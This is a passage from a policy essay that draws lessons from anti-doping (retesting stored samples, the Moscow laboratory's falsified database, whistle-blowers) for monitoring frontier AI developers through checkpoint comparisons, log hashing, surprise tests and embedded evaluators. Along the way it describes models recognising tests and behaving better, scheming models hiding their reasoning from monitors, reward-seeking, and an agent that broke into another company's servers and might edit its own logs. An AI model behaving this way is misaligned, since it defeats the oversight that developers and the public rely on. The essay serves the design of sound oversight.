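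Two steroids, one of them stanozolol, accounted for 58 of the 61 cases. Laboratories had known about both drugs for years, so these athletes had probably relied on the short detection window rather than on an unfamiliar drug. Storing samples and retesting them later is a remedy for both kinds of evasion. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that retesting had uncovered 57% of the 134 violations that affected medals at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012.

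The main drawback is the delay. In October 2026 the CAS's anti-doping division disqualified the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov's results from the 2016 Rio Olympics, the International Testing Agency announced in *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*. A clean athlete who receives a medal ten years late has missed the ceremony and usually the sponsorship. A late penalty may also do little to deter doping, especially by athletes near the end of their careers.

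Westmattelmann and colleagues used a computer simulation to study that trade-off because there were no real data linking storage policies to later doping. Their simulated athletes compete for prize money in yearly rounds. Forty per cent weigh the gains and risks of doping, 30% are influenced by the people around them, 20% refuse on principle and 10% may dope by mistake. Each year the agency tests the top three and seven others chosen at random.

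In the model, an ordinary test catches a doper 20% of the time. A retest is more likely to catch one the longer the sample is stored, with the chance reaching 40% after eight years. The simulation was run 20,000 times, with two to ten stored samples and storage times of two to eight years.

More storage led to much more detection but only slightly less doping. The fitted equations imply that going from the smallest programme to the largest raises the share of athletes caught from about 0.4% to 2.2%, but lowers the share who dope only from about 43.4% to 41.8%. Returns also diminish, with an extension of storage from two years to four lowering doping by 0.36 percentage points and one from six to eight lowering it by 0.23.

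The paper emphasises that longer storage deters athletes, and in the simulation the greater certainty of punishment outweighs the delay. But a drop of less than two points is a weak deterrent effect. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because 26% of athletes dope in the paper's baseline scenario, while its equations give about 43% for the same storage settings. The simulation supports storing samples mainly as a way to catch people and correct results.

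### Who might prepare for an AI test

A developer has more ways to prepare than an athlete because it usually decides what the evaluator sees. It can supply a version with stricter safeguards than customers will get, or keep training the model after the test. The reason may be innocent, such as a late bug fix, but the published result will still be for a different model from the one customers use.

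Developers also run many of their own tests and can choose which results to publish. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its runs. A set of 100 runs has a 37% chance of showing no cheating. A developer that ran five such sets and published only the best would have a 90% chance of reporting a perfect score. To prevent this, a monitor could require developers to register each test before running it, so that a missing result would be obvious.

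Training towards a known test is harder to define as cheating. If a test reveals bad behaviour, the developer ought to correct it, usually through more training. But the model may then learn to behave well only in situations like the test. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks companies use to report on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

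Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a model could end up prepared for tests without anybody planning it. Suppose a developer notices during training that the model is exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. It can fix the scoring and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add examples of good behaviour to cover up the problem. After enough rounds of such corrections, the developer has in effect selected a model for passing its checks. Apollo is most concerned about developers who respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, since written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if nobody has trained it to look good. In another paper published the same month, Apollo found that the training used for commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they think will be rewarded.

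Individual employees may have their own motives for distorting a test. A team about to miss a launch date could add examples resembling the test to the training data, or write off a bad run as a technical fault, without telling senior managers. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping outside tests away from the people who prepare training data and logging everyone who opens the tests. Since the developer benefits from the better result whether or not senior managers knew, it should answer for what its staff do.

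The model itself may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and act differently once released. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's own pre-release testing that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

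All of this is harder to detect if outsiders test only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then the developer has made its corrections, and a model that can hide its aims is at its most capable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before anyone outside can buy it. The Hugging Face intrusion was such a case. Much also depends on things that no test of the model can show, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

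### Surprise tests of models

Unannounced testing carries over easily to models that are already on sale, because the monitor doesn't have to travel as a doping control officer does. It can open ordinary accounts, pay the normal price and mix its questions with those of other customers. If the answers differ markedly from those the evaluator collected before release, the developer should explain why.

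To test models before release, a monitor would need something like athletes' whereabouts filings. Each developer could keep an up-to-date register of the models it is training or using internally, where they run and who can use them. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, could then pick a model and test it that day. Leaving a model off the register would count the same as a missed test. The privacy objection is much weaker for a company than for an athlete because a company has no private life, but the evaluator should still not read employees' messages or work records without a reason.

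Current arrangements don't yet achieve this. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An evaluator that has to agree the subject of each visit in advance can't surprise the developer. Given what happened in weightlifting, even an evaluator with full access would have to keep its plans from those of its own staff who deal with the developer every day.

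A model can recognise a test from the task itself, even if the date is kept secret. The monitor can better address this evaluation awareness by using tasks that closely resemble real work, or records of real use. Surprise is still useful because it limits how much the developer and its staff can prepare.

Test questions are also difficult to keep secret. When an evaluator sends them through the developer's interface, the developer can read them, and they could end up in the next model's training data. The monitor therefore needs a supply of new tests, but it can still use the old ones to detect preparation. If a model does far better on questions its developer has seen than on new ones of equal difficulty, training towards the test is a likely explanation.

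### A passport for checkpoints

Comparing a model's checkpoints is the closest equivalent to the biological passport. Apollo proposes it mainly to detect scheming, which it defines as a model secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. Such a model could pass a final test if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and people couldn't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might not yet have both advantages. Apollo is "very uncertain" about how often this would work and says no such model has yet emerged.

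In the simplest version, the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the full records. Letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly is better, because the evaluator can then follow up on anything odd. In either case the monitor should choose which checkpoints to test, because otherwise the developer could skip one that might reveal a problem.

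Suppose a model talks about deceiving its testers in 1% of runs early in training, 12% halfway through and 1% at the end. A final test would show only the last figure. With the full series, the monitor would know to investigate what changed after the halfway point. Apollo suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting only the training data used between them. It also wants developers to keep a log of what they noticed during training and how they responded, so that a reviewer can tell whether they fixed a problem or hid it.

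The comparison with blood is limited because a healthy adult's haemoglobin should stay fairly steady, whereas training is meant to change the model. A fall from 12% to 1% might mean that the developer has solved the problem. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is acceptable. For now, a strange series of results should lead to an investigation rather than a penalty, especially since CAS has annulled a suspension over passport evidence even though anti-doping has years of experience with it.

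Monitors should also start early. If the first checkpoint they see is nearly finished, its behaviour may already reflect many corrections, just as an athlete's first blood sample may already reflect doping.

### Retesting old models

Storage should work better for AI than for sport, because testing doesn't use up a stored checkpoint as it does a urine sample. Whenever researchers develop a better test or find a new kind of failure, a monitor could test every stored model within weeks, instead of waiting eight years for the best time to retest. The AI Security Institute has already argued for testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after updates.

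A retest could show that a developer's original safety report was wrong, or that a newer model has inherited an old fault. It would also let the monitor correct its own mistakes. Besides the checkpoint, the monitor needs the tools, instructions and safeguards that went with it to reproduce the behaviour customers saw, and the training logs to trace the cause. Developers should probably delete records of customers' conversations much sooner than this other material, or remove anything that identifies people.

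The storage itself is cheap. Keeping 40 checkpoints of five terabytes each, at $20 per terabyte a month, would cost a developer $48,000 a year, or about half a million dollars over ten years. Rerunning the old models and protecting them from theft would cost considerably more. A sensible minimum would be to keep every released version and a few checkpoints from each stage of its training. The stored copies are worthless if someone can alter them, as happened with urine samples in Russia.

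Late findings may discourage developers somewhat more than they discourage athletes, because a company usually expects to be in business ten years later, while a sprinter can retire before the retest. But the company's managers may have left by then, and it will have earned its money from the model within months. As in the doping simulation, monitors would be wise to rely on retesting for detection and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

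### Cost, security and secrecy

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers are under strain from fast development, soaring computing costs and models that are increasingly hard to measure. Testing 20 checkpoints instead of one could make this strain much worse. Apollo says assessments during training needn't delay a release, since evaluators can work while training continues, but the testing would still need funding. A monitor could run short, cheap tests on all the checkpoints and full tests on the few that look unusual, and the levy on developers could pay for the computing.

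Security is a more serious objection. A dishonest or careless evaluator could leak a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who obtained them could run it without safeguards. In an earlier paper on access to models' internals, Apollo Research acknowledges this danger but points out that the cybersecurity industry has solved similar problems, and that evaluators might be able to analyse the internals without being able to copy them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also discuss technical safeguards for remote testing, which have to protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data.

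Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as a new training method. For bulk data, evaluators can work on the developer's machines with strict limits on what they can take away. No comparable safeguard exists for a short secret, because an evaluator who has understood it can't forget it. For short secrets, Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements and notes that financial auditors and chip factories routinely handle rival clients' secrets. It would also help to practise on old training runs, whose secrets matter less, and to bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a year or two.

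Apollo plans to run such assessments itself, so it has an interest in finding these problems solvable. Still, developers already trust hundreds of their own employees with the same secrets, and those employees can also leave for competitors.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator has to protect its unpublished tests just as the developer has to protect its model. The two needs can conflict. Apollo suggests, for instance, that an evaluator who is not allowed to see the training data could send the developer instructions for searching it and get back only scores. This would keep the data private, but the developer would learn exactly what the evaluator was looking for. Where that matters, the evaluator should insist on running the search itself, on the developer's machines, even if it then has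 to accept tighter limits on what it can publish.

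## Secure evidence that the monitored party holds

An evaluator who searches records on a developer's own machines still has to trust that the records are genuine and complete. Russian authorities kept the Moscow laboratory's database for more than three years after WADA suspended the laboratory. Somebody altered the database before WADA's team copied it, and WADA could show this mainly because an insider had already supplied an older copy.

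### A laboratory under orders

When the deputy sports minister ordered the Moscow laboratory to "save" an athlete who had tested positive, the laboratory reported the sample as negative in ADAMS, WADA's results database. Staff then changed the laboratory's internal database, LIMS, to match. Richard McLaren, a law professor whom WADA appointed after the laboratory's former director went to the press, described this method in July 2016, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

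At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the conspirators swapped the urine itself. At night, they passed Russian athletes' bottles through a "mouse hole" drilled in the wall between the secure part of the laboratory and an "operations" room next door. They then opened the bottles and replaced the dirty urine with clean. McLaren found that the sports ministry directed both schemes with help from the FSB, Russia's security service.

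Sealed bottles and code numbers can protect a sample from an outsider or a single dishonest employee. They failed here because the laboratory, the ministry and the agency that knew the athletes' names worked together. An AI developer's testers, log keepers and managers all work for the same company, so a cover-up there would need less cooperation between organisations.

### Russia keeps the data

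For his second report, published in December 2016, McLaren asked for the laboratory's computer records and stored samples but got neither. The records were "unavailable", and Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, had sealed off the samples. WADA then made access to both a condition for reinstating RUSADA, the Russian anti-doping agency, which it had declared non-compliant in 2015.

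In November 2017 Russia's sports minister and the head of its Olympic committee replied in letters that Russian law did not allow WADA to have the samples because they were potential evidence in a criminal case. Neither letter dealt with the electronic data, which Russia could have copied without giving up the originals.

WADA softened its terms in 2018. In June it offered to treat the condition as met if the Investigative Committee unconditionally agreed to provide an authentic copy of the database, the raw measurements behind it and access to the suspicious samples. In September the minister replied that Russia would provide the data, but only after RUSADA's reinstatement and with the Investigative Committee's consent and supervision. A week later WADA's executive committee reinstated RUSADA anyway, on condition that the authentic data arrived by 31 December and that any retesting was complete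 by the following June.

A WADA team went to Moscow in December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on the terms of access, and the deadline passed. Another team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019, and Russia sent 2,262 stored samples in April.

There is a reasonable case for WADA's 2018 decision to reinstate RUSADA. WADA had received no data in almost two years of keeping RUSADA suspended, but it got a copy within four months of reinstating it. WADA had also classed the data requirement as "critical" under new compliance rules, so it could start a fast-track case if Russia broke its promise. But Russia got the reinstatement it wanted before anyone had checked the evidence, and it had known for 15 months exactly which records WADA was after.

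On balance, the decision looks like a defensible risk, mainly because WADA already held a copy to compare the data with. An AI monitor without such a copy should be much more reluctant to lift a restriction on a developer in return for evidence it has not yet handed over.

### How the older copy exposed the changes

WADA had received an extract of the laboratory's database from a whistle-blower in October 2017. It covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015 and contained suspicious initial screening results that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported in ADAMS. This supported McLaren's account before WADA had seen anything from the Russian authorities. Once the 2019 copy arrived, investigators could compare three records of the same sample.

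| Insider's copy | ADAMS | Copy made in 2019 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious screen | Negative | Suspicious screen | The laboratory hid the result, and nobody later erased the screen |
| Suspicious screen | Negative | No suspicious screen | The laboratory hid the result, and somebody later removed the screen |
| No such message | Does not hold messages | Message between staff | Somebody may have planted the message later |
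| Negative | Negative | Negative | The sample was clean, or the laboratory had falsified the entry before the insider copied it |

An insider's copy could be forged, so WADA also had forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne examine the disks. WADA alleged that people in Moscow had backdated files, deleted backups, securely erased other files and selectively removed commands from the system's logs. RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the data. In November 2019 WADA's compliance review committee concluded that the changes were intentional and that some were made during the copying.

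RUSADA disputed the case before CAS, which ruled against it in December 2020. CAS found that data had been deleted and messages planted before and during the copying. The messages appeared to support Russia's claim that the laboratory's former director had falsified results to extort money from athletes.

ADAMS was useful because the Moscow laboratory could not later alter its entries to fit a new story. Some of those entries were false negatives, but they remained as a record of what the laboratory had told WADA at the time. A database outside the monitored party's control therefore can't prevent false entries, but it can stop the party from changing them afterward.

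RUSADA also denied responsibility for any manipulation, and the Investigative Committee, not RUSADA, did control the sealed laboratory. This didn't excuse RUSADA under the compliance rules, because a signatory can accept a duty to deliver a result that partly depends on others, and it can't escape that duty by blaming public authorities. WADA only had to prove that non-compliance was more likely than not.

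Both rules would suit the monitoring of AI developers. If a developer could blame a cloud provider for a missing log, losing an incriminating log would be safer than handing it over. The monitor should only have to show that the developer failed to produce a record it was required to keep.

### List the records before anything goes wrong

A monitor that waits for an incident before asking for records reveals to the developer which ones matter. The monitor should therefore list the records it needs in advance and set a schedule for securing each one.

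| Evidence | What it can show | What to hold outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | How the model behaved at each stage | A digital fingerprint, since a leaked model could be dangerous |
| Training records | Which data and corrections shaped the model | A fingerprint and a dated index |
| Logs of tests and internal use | What the model did, including in discarded runs | Frequent fingerprints, and full copies of safety tests |
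| Incident files | What staff knew, and when | A sealed full copy |
| Staff interviews | What the written records leave out | Notes that the employee has checked and signed |

Brundage and colleagues also propose giving auditors records of how a company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. These could show, for example, that managers cut the computing budget for a safety test shortly before the developer reported that the test had found nothing.

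Developers have legitimate reasons to delete records, such as protecting customers' privacy and saving on storage. An agreed retention period for each type of record would make it easier to tell routine deletion from destruction of evidence. After a serious incident, developers should suspend automatic deletion of anything that might be relevant, including the messages of the team involved.

Full copies held elsewhere give thieves a new target. One answer is to encrypt them and split the key, so that the monitor can open a file only together with a regulator or a court. Opening files this way would be slow, but the process is meant for disputes in which the developer won't cooperate or the monitor doubts what it has received.

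### What a fingerprint proves

For most records, a monitor can hold a fingerprint, called a hash, instead of a copy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters.

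Suppose a developer's internal agents complete 40,000 runs on 3 March. At midnight an automatic system gathers the logs into one file, computes its hash and sends the hash to the monitor, which records the time. The developer keeps the file. In June another company reports that an agent broke into its servers on 3 March, so the monitor asks for that day's file and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since that midnight. If they don't, the file is different from the one hashed that night, and the developer has to explain why.

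Finding a different file that matches an existing hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A developer planning to cheat could instead prepare many innocent and incriminating versions in advance and look for a pair with the same hash. That would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far beyond any computer.

A few refinements make the scheme more useful. If each day's hash also covers the previous day's, the developer can't remove a day or slip one in without changing every later hash. In symbols, with *L* for a day's logs and *H* for the hash function,

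*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *L*ₜ)

If the developer makes a single hash of the whole file, it must reveal all 40,000 runs to prove anything about one of them. It can avoid this by building a Merkle tree, which means hashing each run separately and then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash is left. To prove that a particular run was in the deposit, the developer shows the monitor that run and at most 16 hashes. It should add a random number to each run before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry such as "test passed" and check the guess against the hash.

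A nightly hash does not prove that the logs were true or complete when the hash was made. The Moscow laboratory's staff were falsifying results as they went along, so it could have deposited an accurate hash of its database every night and still have hidden the fraud. Hashes would have exposed the later tampering, though, even without a whistle-blower. A hash of the whole database would have shown only that something had changed, while hashes of single entries would have shown which entries had. Only a full copy could have shown what the missing entries contained.

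The interval between deposits also matters. If an agent breaks into a server at ten in the morning, the developer has 14 hours to edit the log before a midnight deposit. Hourly deposits would reduce this to an hour at most. Neither the agents nor the engineers who run them should have access to the logging system. An agent that can hack into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, might be able to edit the record of what it did.

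A developer can still refuse to hand over a file or say that a disk failed. The hash then proves only that the file existed, so the monitor also needs a rule that treats an unexplained loss as a breach.

### Check for missing records

In sport, the collection officer's paperwork shows how many samples a laboratory should have, so the laboratory can't easily deny receiving one. A monitor of AI developers needs a similar count from a source other than the developer's logs.

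Computing bills are one way to check a developer's logs. If a cloud provider billed for 10 million chip-hours in a month and the logs show 9.2 million, the developer should be able to explain the other 800,000. Idle machines and crashed jobs might account for most of them, but so might an undisclosed training run. This check works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, where the monitor may have to rely on electricity meters or the records of the system that assigns jobs to chips.

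The monitor can also start its own runs, without telling the staff who keep the logs, and check whether they appear in the logs. If 5% of runs go missing at random, the chance that all of 60 planted runs would be logged is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the monitor would very probably notice. But someone hiding evidence would choose which runs to delete, so some of the planted runs should contain behaviour that a developer might want to hide, such as an agent trying to get round a restriction in a harmless imitation of a real system.

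### What evaluators can see and publish now

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give outsiders much more access than they had at the start of 2026, but the evidence remains largely under the companies' control.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

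OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each cover a specified subject. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

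| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and staff, for agreed questions |
| Company's right to redact | Can require redaction of sensitive information | Can request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's right to reply | Can disclose that the company redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

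OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Major models come out only a few months apart, so a long delay could do as much damage as a redaction, because customers would have moved on to the next model by the time the report appeared. A maximum delay of, for example, 30 days would still leave time to fix a security flaw.

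Apollo's agreement, unusually, bars it from publishing what it learns from interviews with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its records. In Moscow, the staff knew that the records were false. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps offset this control, provided Apollo can specify what OpenAI refused to confirm.

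Evaluators' rights have improved quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. By November, METR could at least tell readers where important evidence was missing.

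### A public verdict on private evidence

So far, these rights have been tested in METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and began before Anthropic announced the embedded team. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

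Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) led with the doubling, but the team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

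The public benchmarks thus do not show whether progress has barely sped up or almost tripled. METR's confidence in a roughly twofold speedup rested partly on other evidence that most readers will never see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing sensitive information.

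Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material left out. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is probably the finding a government would most want to check, but outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers go faster. Anthropic also says that some safety information could help malicious actors.

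These reasons are serious, because publishing one company's methods for faster progress could intensify a race between AI companies. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

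Anthropic's August risk report shows how a public version can differ from a private one without containing a false statement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

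The difference matters because Anthropic uses such measurements to decide when to apply extra caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

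A developer can keep secrets from competitors without making one evaluator the only outsider who sees the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. A government institute with security-cleared staff would probably keep the report more secure than a congressional committee would, though the committee has more power to demand it.

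Redactions could also expire, since a training method that gives a company an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later. The evaluator and the company could agree on a date for releasing the full report, and the evaluator could deposit a hash of it on the day it publishes the redacted version. Once the full report is out, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the redacted passages. Information about how to misuse a model might need to stay secret for longer.

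### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a brief check from a deep investigation. Level 1 matches the best practice in use at the start of 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. Auditors at Level 4 could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

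METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond what most evaluators had when Brundage and his colleagues wrote, and in some respects it resembles level 2. But deeper access doesn't automatically raise the level of assurance. WADA's team copied the disks in the Moscow laboratory itself, and it might still have accepted 23 terabytes of doctored data as genuine if it had had nothing to compare them with.

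Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that companies' new openness produces useful results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If an evaluator reads a log on a company screen but can't keep a copy, and the company later disputes what the log showed, there are only two conflicting accounts.

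A monitor could make its reports more informative by stating how it knows each important fact. A company's statement is the weakest basis. Seeing the record in the company's own system is better, and comparing that record with a copy or hash held elsewhere is better still. For claims about how a model behaves, the monitor can often rerun the test on a checkpoint whose hash it already holds. On this scale, the Moscow laboratory's negative results in ADAMS had the weakest basis, because they were only the laboratory's own statements.

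Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a monitor's approval of a developer's logging system should lapse when the developer replaces that system.

### No known forgeries by AI developers

Searches up to early December 2026 found no public case of a frontier developer falsifying evidence for an outside monitor. There are disputes about what companies tested, how they interpreted their own rules and what they left out of public reports, but these are not accusations of falsifying evidence.

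The absence of known forgeries is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators have rarely held earlier copies of a developer's records and would have had trouble recognising a forgery. The Moscow scheme ran for several years before outsiders could prove it. Still, forging the logs of a large AI company would involve systems that many employees use, and some of those employees might disclose it. Leaving out an awkward test or choosing a favourable checkpoint takes fewer people and is easier to excuse, so monitors should probably put more effort into checking for missing records than for forged ones.

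Daily hashes are worth having in any case, because they cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. They would also help an honest developer. If a former employee or a rival accused it of rewriting a safety log, it could give the monitor the file to check against the hash from the day in question.

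## Protect and use insiders' reports

The older copy of the Moscow database came from an insider, as did most of what outsiders first learned about Russian doping. Routine tests had not exposed the scheme because the people behind it controlled the laboratory. Monitors of AI developers will probably need insiders' reports too, but American law does little to protect employees who take concerns to a private evaluator.

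### From a first tip to a public scandal

Vitaly Stepanov worked for RUSADA, and his wife, Yuliya Stepanova, ran the 800 metres for Russia. He began giving WADA information in 2010, "with no success", according to *Unfair decision based on wrong and untrue information* (Stepanova and Stepanov, 2016). In early 2013 the international athletics federation charged her with blood doping. She accepted a two-year ban and sent WADA a ten-page statement admitting that she had used steroids and EPO between 2007 and 2012 and explaining how a cover-up had kept her from ever testing positive. The charge came from her biological passport, so monitoring helped turn her into a witness, but it had revealed only her own doping and nothing about the officials who protected her.

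WADA was badly placed to follow this up. The Code contained no duties to investigate until its 2015 version. Even then, the WADA Independent Commission's *The Independent Commission Report #1* (2015) found WADA "ill equipped" to carry them out. WADA conducted few audits of signatories, and these relied on self-reporting. If it found a signatory non-compliant, it could only inform others, such as the IOC, and leave the penalty to them. Jack Robertson, WADA's chief investigator, later said he had put the couple in touch with the German journalist Hajo Seppelt.

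The German broadcaster ARD showed Seppelt's documentary, which included secret recordings, on 3 December 2014. Thirteen days later WADA named a three-person commission under its former president, Richard Pound. By then WADA had held Stepanov's information for about four years, during which Russian athletes competed at the London and Sochi Olympics.

The Pound commission reported in November 2015 that doping was widespread in Russian athletics. Coaches supplied the drugs, RUSADA's testers took bribes and the Moscow laboratory hid positive tests. By the end of the year WADA had suspended the laboratory and declared RUSADA non-compliant, and the athletics federation had suspended its Russian member, according to WADA's *Annual Report 2015*.

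The WADA Independent Commission could not corroborate claims that the sports ministry directly interfered in the testing, although it did not believe the ministry was unaware of what went on. Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's director, later supplied the missing evidence. The commission had accused him of helping to extort money from athletes and recommended his permanent removal. He moved to the United States and in May 2016 told The New York Times how he had helped to run a state doping programme, which included swapping samples at Sochi. Two months later, McLaren's first report supported his account. A monitor that listened only to people with clean records would have missed the most important witness in the case.

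### What it cost them

The Stepanovs left Russia and say they received threats from December 2014 onwards. Vitaly Mutko, then Russia's sports minister, told the WADA Independent Commission that the whistleblowers disgusted him and had no right to make their recordings. The commission remarked that many sports organisations "treat whistleblowers more harshly than they treat the dopers" they inform on.

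Stepanova's ban ended in January 2015, and she hoped to run at the 2016 Rio Olympics. According to an IOC notice, the athletics federation cleared her to compete internationally as a neutral athlete because of her "truly exceptional contribution" to protecting clean athletes. The IOC still kept her out of Rio, mainly because the Olympic Charter did not allow for neutral athletes and her own record failed the "ethical requirements" for entry (IOC, 2016). The IOC argued that she had doped for at least five years and spoke up only after the system stopped protecting her. It also barred every Russian athlete who had ever served a doping ban. It invited her and her husband to attend the Games as guests.

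The Charter argument has some merit, since national committees normally enter the athletes. But, as Stepanova and Stepanov pointed out, the IOC had just created a refugee team for the same Games. They also disputed the IOC's statement that Stepanova had declined to run for Russia. According to their transcript, she told the ethics commission that she would accept a place if the Russian committee offered one. The Russian committee's president had already ruled that out.

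The ethical argument would be a bad rule for any monitor, because people who took part in a cover-up usually know the most about it, and many of them talk only once they are in trouble themselves. The Code therefore allows shorter bans for "substantial assistance", though Stepanova says she never requested one. That August, CAS ruled that the IOC's blanket rule on past bans was unenforceable. The Russian swimmer Yuliya Efimova, who had served a ban, won two silver medals in Rio, while Stepanova did not compete.

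Rodchenkov has lived in hiding in the United States, and Russia has sought his arrest.

### Investigators, a reporting channel and a criminal law

The Pound commission told WADA to adopt a policy for protecting whistleblowers and to hire qualified investigators. In 2016 WADA appointed Günter Younger, a German police officer who had sat on the commission, to lead a new intelligence and investigations department. In 2017 it launched Speak Up, an online channel for reporting doping anonymously. When WADA received the insider's copy of the Moscow database that October, it now had a department that could use the data.

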